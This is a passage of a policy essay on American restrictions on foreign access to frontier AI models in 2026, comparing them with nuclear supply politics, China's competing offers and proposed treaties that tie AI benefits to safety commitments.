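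Distillation is probably the government's best argument. If a rival can rebuild part of a model from its answers, access gradually transfers the model to that rival. The Harvard essay argues that this is weak because the deemed-export rules exclude finished programs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Even if the government were right, distillation takes a huge number of requests, which would justify limits on volume or checks on large customers, but hardly a ban on everyone without an American passport or residence permit.

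The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. The letter did not use this theory, since it named the models rather than particular outputs.

Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. The chip rule of November 2026 avoided the question by controlling the sale of hardware instead of its remote use.

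This uncertainty is a practical problem for foreign governments. Buyers of reactor fuel at least had an agreement with the American government, though Congress could change the terms, as India found at Tarapur. ENISA's agreement was with Anthropic, and a confidential letter from the Commerce Department to the company overrode it.

### What the allies said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that weekend that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call". Britain asked for an exemption. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that Washington would refuse.

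France hosted that year's G7 summit at Évian, which opened days after the order, and President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive there. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for lunch and asked for an American-led coalition that would set binding safety rules and give its members structured access to advanced models. RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency announced the same month that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm. The order did not involve Palantir, but the agency's decision reflected the same wish to depend less on American suppliers.

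More than a hundred security experts from the United States and allied countries also objected, signing an open letter organised by the cybersecurity specialist Alex Stamos that asked the government to reverse the order. Their main worry was collective defence, because Europe and America share much of their software and often respond to attacks together.

Kerry compares the order to the Snowden affair of 2013, when he was running the Commerce Department. After leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic, President Obama reassured the public that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, and everyone else understood that it applied to them. The administration later published more about its surveillance and added protections for foreigners, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. The June order also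 treated people differently by nationality, this time in a product that customers were paying for. If Kerry is right, some of the distrust will outlast the order by many years.

So far, European governments have acted much less dramatically than they have spoken. In the last week of June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica. Chandler reports that about 90 per cent of the British government's cloud spending still goes to large American companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that nobody, including China, was close enough in chips and data centres to make the Trump administration reconsider.

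### The trusted-partner list

During the cut-off, European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that would have protected allied users from such orders, but Washington made no commitment. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said the EU hoped to step up its talks on access to Mythos, and that in the meantime it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work. That month the Commission published an action plan that includes secure access to advanced models. European and American officials also began planning a regular technology dialogue.

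In the United States, the phrase came to refer to a list of companies. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group whose names it had given to the government. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as hoping this would not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

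A week or so later, CNBC reported that officials had started deciding which organisations could use new frontier models early, a decision companies had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the story, includes a White House denial that it approves releases. In August the administration finished its framework for vetting models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre often criticises Trump, but the framework's secrecy is not in dispute. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for a place on a list whose workings nobody outside the administration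 understands.

Foreign governments know even less. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. A government can't weigh a company's offer without knowing whether the company is free to make it.

The agreements Washington has announced since July cover technology protection, supply chains and chip sales. In November, members of Pax Silica signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains. It set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. The same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the sale of chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). No published agreement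 appears to guarantee any foreign government access to a frontier model.

Governments almost anywhere can buy the public versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September update, Fable 5.1, went on general sale while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Little public information is available about the restricted models.

| Government | What is known about its access to restricted models |
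|---|---|
| Britain | AISI tests new models, in some cases with safeguards off; no exemption in June |
| European Union | GPT-5.5-Cyber; a June agreement on Mythos for ENISA, still in talks in July |
| India | Unnamed organisations joined Glasswing in June; status since the order unclear |
| Switzerland | As for India |
| Emirates | Asked in July for trusted partners to have a say; receives chips without a licence |
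| Qatar | Chip deal in November; no announced access to models |

India and Switzerland are the only countries outside the American alliance system known to have received restricted model access. Anthropic provided it, and there is no sign that either country promised Washington anything in return. So there is no known case yet of such access winning a non-aligned state's cooperation.

Washington has been more willing to send the Gulf states chips, which it can't take back, than to promise them access to the strongest models, which a company could cut off within hours. This is odd if diffusion is the main worry. One reason for the difference is that the chip deals bring large sales and investment. Another is that a restricted model is dangerous as soon as it arrives, whereas chips become dangerous only if somebody trains or obtains a dangerous model to run on them.

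Britain has done better than its failure in June suggests. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and by December it was testing OpenAI's strongest model with the safeguards off, which is closer access than any paying customer gets. British officials have also been trying out frontier models to defend government networks, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Developers want AISI's skill at finding out what a model can do. A country with such skill can trade it for access, but very few non-aligned states have it.

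### What the cut-off protected

If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers can check it because most of the models it named are sold to the public. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On this evidence, the order barely changed d.

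Officials had some excuse on the first day. They had a worrying report from a serious company about a model that had been public for three days and, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people. They could not know how far the bypass went, and a pause of a few days while experts investigated would have been easy to defend.

The order's treatment of Mythos 5 is much harder to justify. Amazon's researchers had got past restrictions that Anthropic built for Fable 5. Anthropic had already lifted most of those restrictions for vetted users of Mythos 5, so a way around them was of little use to those users. Shutting out a German power company or an Indian software maintainer did nothing about the reported problem, and it took a better tool away from people who were fixing security holes. American defenders got Mythos 5 back on 26 June.

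A cut-off can only delay the spread of these capabilities. In 2025 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the strongest closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and by 2026 the gap had shrunk to about four months, as The Decoder reports. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. But the delay helps only if defenders use it. Glasswing was designed to help them do so, and the order interrupted it.

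### What it cost

Fable 5 was offline for 19 of its 84 days as Anthropic's newest public model, before Fable 5.1 replaced it. Few customers would have suffered badly, since older models kept working. A hospital or ministry that had rebuilt its systems around Fable 5 would have lost more, and a diplomatic offer is supposed to attract customers like these.

The greater damage is to r, the reliability of supply, because the next cut-off could also come without notice or a stated reason. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause pushes governments and developers towards a rival's technology, and Chinese open models are the obvious backup.

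Nobody seems to have turned down an American offer because of what happened in June, and the Europeans who complained loudest joined Pax Silica within two weeks. Similarly, after the United States stopped taking enrichment orders in 1974, customers kept buying American fuel while European plants were being built. The more likely damage is that the United States will find it harder to exchange hosted access for commitments, though it can still sell that access. Governments will keep using American models because they are the best, but they have less reason to give up anything lasting, such as a Chinese supplier or a national AI project, for access they could lose.

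Clear rules for cutting off access would recover some of the lost value. RUSI asks who decides which users get which level of access, by what published criteria, and how users who are refused can appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish which technical features make a model a concern, so that developers know where the limit is.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. It scores how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The June bypass would have scored very low on the first measure. If a government promised to act only above a certain score, customers could judge their risk of losing access. But the companies writing the scale also sell the models it would rate,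 and the scale would need an independent judge, which the reactor agreement between Canada and India lacked.

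## How non-aligned states choose between suppliers, 2023–2026

In February 2026, four months before Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models, governments at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi issued a declaration of what they wanted from AI. The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was also the first in the Global South. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 supporting countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, as well as the United States and China.

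### What governments ask for

The 90 governments that signed the New Delhi text wanted affordable access to AI resources, training for workers and officials, shared research facilities, and open-source applications "where appropriate". They promised almost nothing in return. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in under a thousand words, and the passage on security relies on "industry-led voluntary measures". Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a similar demand for access came with a duty to admit inspectors. The New Delhi text did not require any government to supply chips or accept checks, which is probably why Washington and Beijing could both sign it.

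*The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) tracks government projects in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, and finds six recurring pressures behind them. Governments want to keep sensitive data under their own law, keep services running through a disruption, oversee security themselves, build up local industry, avoid depending on one supplier, and preserve their languages and culture. At least three of these come from worry about what a foreign supplier or its government might do.

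Non-aligned states also want a say in the rules. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's economic affairs minister, told the state news agency ANTARA that joining China's new AI organisation as a founder was strategically important for keeping global AI governance centred on people. At the organisation's launch in Shanghai, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

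### What China and the United Nations offer

President Xi Jinping set out China's offer in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, two weeks after Washington lifted its order against Anthropic. The Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. China will also set up AI application centres with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings.

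A thousand training places a year is modest, about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. The application centres may matter more, but Xi did not say how large they would be or who would own the computers.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is the political half of the offer. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Iran were among those that signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Cao and Sun (2026), writing in Chinese for Xinhua, report that there were 38 founding members by November. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, and its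 foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, so members have so far gained a seat in a body that hasn't started work.

China's stated aim closely addresses the recipients' complaints. In October a foreign ministry spokesman said that every country should gain the basic ability to develop AI by itself, and that China respects each country's "digital sovereignty" (Li and Xie (2026), for China News Service). In July Xi had also objected to stretching national security too far in AI, a complaint that would be familiar to buyers waiting for American licences.

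China's most valuable offering, its open-weight models, was already available before the speech. Chinese companies release many of the strongest models of this kind. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that their popularity gives Beijing a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Schaefer thinks China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies mostly did poorly, but that this offer is more attractive because developing countries can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules that others wrote.

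The United Nations has much less to offer. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a voluntary fund for AI capacity in poorer countries, with a starting target of one to three billion dollars. One billion dollars would not buy the 50,000 H100 chips that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let one country import. The UN can, however, offer a forum where Togo has the same formal standing as the United States. In 2024 China used that forum to get a resolution on building AI capacity adopted by consensus.

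American companies sell better chips and models than China's do, but American officials have left several of the recipients' demands unanswered. Chavez pointed out in February that the White House had not guaranteed uninterrupted access to American AI, or the right to keep operating if American policy changed. The June cut-off then showed foreign governments why such guarantees matter. Chavez also noted that the White House had not promised that data would stay in the customer's country, or said whether a customer could run Chinese models alongside American ones. American law can also compel an American provider to hand over data stored abroad, although a customer that encrypts its data and keeps the keys can limit what the provider can produce.

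### How good the free alternative is

A government that declines an offer of model access can still use any model it can download. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open one.

On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. That makes Kimi about level with the best closed models of early September, and Ergo with those of early June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. So six months after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, they could download an American model with roughly comparable general scores and a Chinese one with higher scores. Europe also has open releases, such as Large 4 from the French company Mistral.

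Other estimates are close. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The newsletter Interconnects judged in July that the previous Kimi model, K3, had cut the gap from 6–9 months to about 3–5. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three index points behind the best closed one, at 60 per cent of the price. It found that both kinds could do jobs that take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models were still better at longer ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the lag, 4.4 months, is slightly longer than Epoch's.

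Cyber capability is the most important exception. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier. AISI had earlier estimated a gap of about four months on cyber tasks, so the gap may have widened again after Mythos Preview's jump in April. But the two groups measure the gap differently, which could explain part of the difference.

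The value of a three- or six-month lead over open models depends on the use. A health ministry that takes a year to put a model into service gains little from starting three months ahead, but someone defending a power grid gains a great deal because attackers will have the open model too. American offers of frontier access are therefore likely to win concessions mainly from governments that care about cyber defence, but Washington has been least willing to share the models useful for that purpose.

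Open models have weaknesses too. A large model needs data-centre chips to run, so downloading one removes dependence on its developer but not on chipmakers. Future releases are also uncertain. Schaefer notes that frontier models are becoming expensive to give away, and more dangerous. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models. If releases stopped, a government would keep the copies it had but fall further behind the frontier each month.

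### National AI projects

Many governments are funding their own AI projects. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries. Chavez counted nearly 130 in more than 50 countries in January 2026, up from roughly 40 in 30 countries in 2024. Their totals differ because there is no agreed definition of a project, but both report rapid growth.

Most of these projects either train a national model or buy computing power and decide who gets to use it. How much independence they bring depends on what would still work if the foreign supplier left. The table breaks India's programme, the largest that Chavez describes, into its parts. The last column is an inference from how each part works.

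| Part of India's programme | Who controls it | If American supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AIKosha, a store of Indian datasets | Indian government | Little change |
| Subsidised computing from several providers | Indian government decides who gets it | Existing machines keep running |
| Indian-language models, such as BharatGen and Sarvam AI's | Indian developers, with public money | Existing models keep working; training better ones gets harder |
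| Chips and software tools | Mostly American companies | No newer chips, and no spares |

In a cut-off, India would keep what it had built but lose the means to improve it. That would protect it against a sudden, short cut-off like June's, which lasted less than three weeks, but much less against one that lasted three years. India made a similar choice with CIRUS, a reactor that needed no foreign fuel, but a reactor from 1960 was still useful in 1990, and AI chips age much faster.

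A national model can also give a country less independence than the name suggests. Many developers start from somebody else's open weights, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data, so a country may adapt a model without knowing what it was trained on. A Swiss public consortium avoided this problem by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and training code. Few poor countries have public supercomputers, but they could reuse the Swiss work for free.

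Small AI tools may offer the most independence for the money. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone, and a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. No foreign government could withdraw either of these. But a government that wants to find vulnerabilities in its banking software still needs a model close to the frontier.

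### India and Indonesia

India deals with nearly every supplier. American cloud companies run data centres there, its public programme uses American chips, and it joined Pax Silica during the February summit. Members pledge to coordinate on investment security and export enforcement, and to reduce "excessive dependencies", by which Washington mainly means dependence on China. India joined without giving up its own models, and it has not excluded Chinese technology entirely. In early 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would stop users' data from going to China.

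Hosting DeepSeek domestically lets India use a Chinese model while keeping its data and owing China no favors. This approach works only for models with open weights.

Indonesia accepted less from each side and has fewer alternatives. It became a founding member of WAICO in July, which gives it a place in China's training programme. The organisation's founding principles are general, such as respect for the UN Charter and AI that is "beneficial, safe, fair", and no duty to buy Chinese technology or support Chinese positions appears in the published accounts. Indonesia still needs American chips, and the November licence rule covers both it and Brazil, another WAICO founder. The rule also covers Singapore, which fits an effort to stop smuggling better than an attempt to punish WAICO's members, though Indonesian officials could reasonably wonder whether punishment was a motive.

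Kazakhstan went furthest by joining both groups, and the State Department objected. Washington has not made leaving WAICO a condition of chip supply, so joining both has had little downside so far. If it did, countries that stayed in WAICO would lose that supply.

Suppliers have won few changes in behaviour in return for AI technology. The clearest change in return for American technology is still G42's break with its Chinese partners. India's Pax Silica pledge is a smaller example, and India may have wanted to rely less on China anyway. There is no public record of a government adopting an AI safety rule, or opening its AI projects to outside checks, in return for access from any supplier, partly because no supplier seems to have asked. American conditions have concerned China and money, while the published Chinese conditions have concerned joining Chinese-led initiatives.

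### Does competition loosen safeguards?

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition between suppliers explains much of how nuclear weapons spread. Because suppliers want market share, a customer can win a lower price, a better product and easier rules on its use by starting a bidding war, or just by letting each seller know that others are interested. Only the great powers can stop this, by organising suppliers into a cartel that sets the same terms for everyone. This is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are bitter rivals.

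India used competition between suppliers to get better terms for its first research reactor. It signed an agreement with France in 1951 and made sure other Western suppliers heard about its talks. British officials worried that they were "running a bad third". In 1955 Britain gave India the designs for a better reactor than the French had offered, and more control over it.

Romania wanted hot cells like those the United States had supplied to Iran, and negotiated with the American company General Atomics while sounding out British, French, Swedish and West German suppliers. In 1978 it bought them from a French company that offered a much better price and less intrusive inspections. Romania had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1983 its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, ordered scientists to use the cells to extract plutonium, and two years later they did.

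Gheorghe also argues from the number of countries that acquired nuclear weapons. There were seven between 1945 and 1974, when the market was open, two between 1975 and 1990, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed, and one between 1991 and 2014. These totals overstate the slowdown, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had bombs by 1952, when the market was barely forming. Without them, there were four new nuclear states in the 22 years to 1974 and two in the next 16, a modest slowdown. The threat of losing American troops also held back South Korea at least as much as any cartel did.

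Her 2019 forecast has been fairly accurate. She wrote that Saudi Arabia could play suppliers off against one another, and that the United States might then stop insisting on the pledge to give up fuel-making. The United States dropped that demand in July 2026, although competition explains only part of the concession.

The argument fits AI models much better than AI chips. Several companies in rival countries compete to have developers build on their open weights, and buyers don't need to bargain for looser terms because suppliers can't check or enforce any terms once a model is downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have removed American models from the market and left the Chinese ones, which, the German Marshall Fund notes, export controls can't reach.

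Chips are different because American designs still dominate. Washington tightened its terms for Indonesia and Brazil in November although both had China as a friendly alternative, and the Emirates won licence-free chips by moving away from Chinese suppliers, not by threatening to return to them. That could change if China starts to export good chips in large numbers. Huawei exhibited a large AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the Shanghai conference (Fortune, 2026), but the exhibit is little evidence of how many Huawei could spare for Indonesia.

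Competition could also give way to something like a cartel. Schaefer expects Beijing to demand more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also in the DigiChina forum, thinks AI safety may be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests are starting to overlap. If both governments kept their most dangerous models from being released openly, dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly, much as the spread of nuclear technology slowed when the superpowers began to cooperate on exports in 1975. But non-aligned states would lose their best alternative to a deal with either supplier. Poorer countries called the nuclear suppliers a secret cartel, and they would have the same reason to object to this arrangement.

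### Is it dependence anyway?

Wiaterek and Snoeij also object that AI benefit sharing, like foreign aid, is a contest for soft power, but with fewer countries able to supply anything. In the 1960s, a country seeking aid could turn to Sweden or Canada. Two countries dominate the supply of frontier AI, and competition between them may only give other governments a choice of whom to depend on.

The usual argument against seeking full independence in AI is that no country, including the United States and China, can develop it entirely alone. Kerry cites a joint study by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies that found this. On this view, a sensible government seeks interdependence it can manage, keeping control where feasible and buying the rest.

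That is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because interdependence can be very unequal. An American president who cut off the Netherlands, the home of ASML, would have something to lose. Chavez makes a related point about Pax Silica, where countries that produce part of the supply chain gain some leverage, but concedes that not every partner can play that role. For a country like Tanzania, which has no equivalent of ASML, an open model on its own servers is probably the least dependent option, even though the servers come from abroad.

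Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather see recipients use their bargaining power as customers. They suggest India as a champion, since in 2025 it was the largest market open to the big technology companies and OpenAI's second largest, and it could demand terms that would also benefit smaller countries. India has the bargaining power to try, but it is doubtful that it would use it for others, because its nuclear diplomacy appealed to fairness but mostly won exceptions for India. Smaller states could bargain as a bloc, but the two groups they have been joining, Pax Silica and WAICO, are each led by one of the suppliers.

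## Tying AI benefits to safety commitments: designs and a worked offer

Since 2023 researchers have drafted several agreements that could make a country's access to AI depend on its safety rules. Each has to specify what members get, what they promise, who checks compliance, and what happens to a member that cheats. Most are much more precise about the promises than the benefits, so a non-aligned government could easily work out what it would lose by joining but not what it would gain.

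### Certificates for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government held its AI developers to an agreed minimum standard. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The organization, or a separate body, would share safe AI with its members.

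Governments often avoid enforcing trade penalties because each would rather leave the cost to others. Under this plan, a member that failed to enforce the penalties could lose its own certificate. The idea comes from civil aviation and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

The plan would suit a poor country fairly well. The organization could monitor firms for a government without its own regulator, so joining would be cheap. Elsewhere, national regulators would normally oversee their own firms, which would give foreign inspectors less chance to learn a leading developer's methods.

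But this also means each government would police its own national champions. Washington has not published the framework it uses to vet frontier models, so an outside body would struggle to certify even the United States. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because customs officers can see where a car was built but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes.

The penalty also depends on most large markets taking part. If China stayed out, a country that lost its certificate could still trade with China and buy its chips, much as nuclear buyers in the 1970s could turn to France. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group, partly because other countries might agree to join if they saw it working.

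### Treaties that limit training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, including military models. Government AI safety institutes would test these models, with access to their inner workings, and governments would have to pause any project that the institutes judged an unacceptable risk. Accredited private firms could audit each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute those customers used.

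None of these provisions gives anything to a country without a frontier developer. Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives separately and conclude that trade and benefit sharing are the most promising. They cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. This finding favours the approach of Trager and colleagues. The treaty from Scholefield and colleagues leaves each government to enforce the pause and sets no penalty for one that refuses. The tests may not settle arguments either, since Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

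Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went much further and proposed giving a single, highly secure international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above a limit (the paper suggested 10²⁴ operations) everywhere else and check one another's compliance. Countries that stayed out, or joined and cheated, would lose access to AI chips and to the designs and machines for making them.

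Members would share what the laboratory produced. The first results would probably be scientific, such as new medicines, and sharing them with one more country would cost almost nothing. If researchers could make more general systems safe, economic gains from those systems would follow. This is the most generous of the drafts, and it resembles the international authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted in 1946. But admitting scientists from every member could endanger the laboratory's secrets, so most countries might join only the ban, not the most advanced research. A non-aligned state would then have to trust a laboratory whose work it could not see.

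The ban would also affect many more people now than in 2023, when the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, one buyer could have imported enough H100 chips each year without a licence to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the ban into a draft treaty. Its one-sentence article on benefits commits members to cooperate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits globally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty went further, giving members a right to peaceful technology and a promise of exchange, and many of them still felt let down.

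The obligations in Miotti's treaty are much firmer. Members would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. One H100 could do 10²¹ of the 16-bit operations used earlier in about 33 days, so the rules could apply to a university laboratory. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later over an inspection agency. They would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the countries most able to run such a project, could each veto a response. Baruch had tried to remove the veto in 1946 because of much the same problem.

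*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five existing security arrangements to draw lessons. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both attract members by helping them use nuclear technology and chemistry for peaceful purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one plan for checking compliance with that treaty because it feared the plan would expose proprietary information, and AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

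Syria shows how little the loss of membership benefits can achieve. After the country used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges, a weak penalty for a government willing to use poison gas. Suspending benefits might work better for lesser offences, such as failing to report a data centre.

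### Starting from the benefits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's framework starts from the benefits. Its pillars are redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and non-proliferation. The Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists practical ideas from a workshop held that September. A hub built on India's public supercomputers could give partner countries compute credits, host models in many languages and train officials from those countries. Companies could pool AI patents, as some drug makers have done, and release models under open licences with safeguards.

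Most of these offers would add little risk, because the workshop wanted efficient, basic models. An Indian hub would also partly address the concerns of Wiaterek and Snoeij, two of the framework's authors, who warn against schemes that rely too heavily on American or Chinese control. But the workshop did not specify an inspector or a penalty. It asked India to have the signatories of its February 2026 summit declaration commit to open-weight models, but the declaration did not include that commitment.

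In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) focus on reliable supply and ask the G7 to create enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no such guarantee when the June order overrode its agreement with Anthropic.

The United States could also act alone, sharing money, monitored access to models or help with cyber defence in return for support for its export controls. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if it had a commanding lead, it might offer rivals limited benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic interests. A larger lead would make that promise harder to believe, because other countries would be less able to punish the United States for breaking it. Rewarding countries for giving up frontier projects would also give them a reason to start one.

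A state without a frontier project might settle for money and services, but a state that had to close one would probably want something Washington could not take back, such as model weights or a say in how the United States uses its strongest systems. Granting either would mean sharing power as well as benefits.

| Design | What members get | What they promise | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
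| Certified countries | Open markets, chips and shared safe AI | To regulate developers to a common standard | An international body checks governments, which check firms | Loss of certificate, markets and perhaps chips |
| Conditional safety treaty | No stated benefit | Audits, and a pause if risks are unacceptable | Safety institutes, accredited auditors, perhaps international inspectors | Each state enforces its own rules |
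| Shared laboratory | Research results and a share of economic gains | No advanced training elsewhere | Members check one another | No chips or chipmaking equipment |
| Compute-cap treaty | Good-faith cooperation on sharing | No models above the cap | Self-reporting, then an agency still to be negotiated | Report to the Security Council |
| Oxford workshop | Models, data, compute credits and training | Licences with safeguards | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
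| American sharing | Money, model access, help with defence | Whatever Washington negotiates | Washington, or a body both sides accept | Loss of future benefits |

### An offer to one country

Suppose the United States makes an offer to an imaginary middle-income country of 40 million people. The country belongs to both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It runs Chinese open models on a few hundred chips, rents American cloud services, and has good engineers but no frontier developer.

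The United States asks the country to register its large data centres, license training runs above an agreed size and let an outside institute test the resulting models. The country must also keep American chips and services from customers that Washington has barred. Scholefield and colleagues list ways to check some of this from outside, including satellite images and measurements of heat and electricity use. Inspectors could also ask to see a suspicious site, as they can under the chemical weapons ban.

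The offer lets the country stay in the Chinese organisation and keep using Chinese models. Asking it to give these up would raise C (what the country sacrifices) but do little for safety, because anyone can download the models. Like the Emirates' nuclear agreement, the offer comes before the country has much to close down.

The commitments last three years and then come up for renewal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states may have more confidence in conditions for ending limits on AI if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. It also notes that a state's reasons for signing may depend heavily on the gap between the leading country and the next. It assumes the gap between the United States and China will stay at about seven months. Estimates of the gap between closed and open models have been shorter. If either gap closed, the country would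 get less for the same concessions, so it would have good reason to refuse a permanent commitment.

### Four ways to deliver the benefit

| Package | Value to the country | Diffusion | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What each side can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Can pay for anything, including a rival's AI | Low, unless it pays for risky technology | Future payments only | The country sees each payment; the supplier may not see how the country spends it |
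| Metered hosted access | Frontier models without the cost of building them | Misuse and distillation, which quotas slow | Yes, within hours | The host sees usage; the country cannot easily tell which model answered |
| Rented compute in the supplier's country | Can train and run its own models | Trained models that the country takes home | Yes, except for those models | The provider sees the customer and the amount of compute, and something of the work |
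| Chips on the country's soil | Most control, and a local industry | Resale, remote rental or seizure | Only spares and future shipments | Location and power use, but not reliably the work |

Money is the safest package for the supplier, but the recipient country would worry that the payments might stop. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that could help by buying shares in AI companies and distributing the dividends, an idea known as an AI growth bond. Payments would then rise with the industry's profits and would not need an annual aid budget vote.

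Subsidised hosted access could be worth more than the few months' lead over open models suggests, because it also saves users money. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in early 2025, modest use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month. That was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of performance have been falling quickly, so this part of the subsidy's value will shrink.

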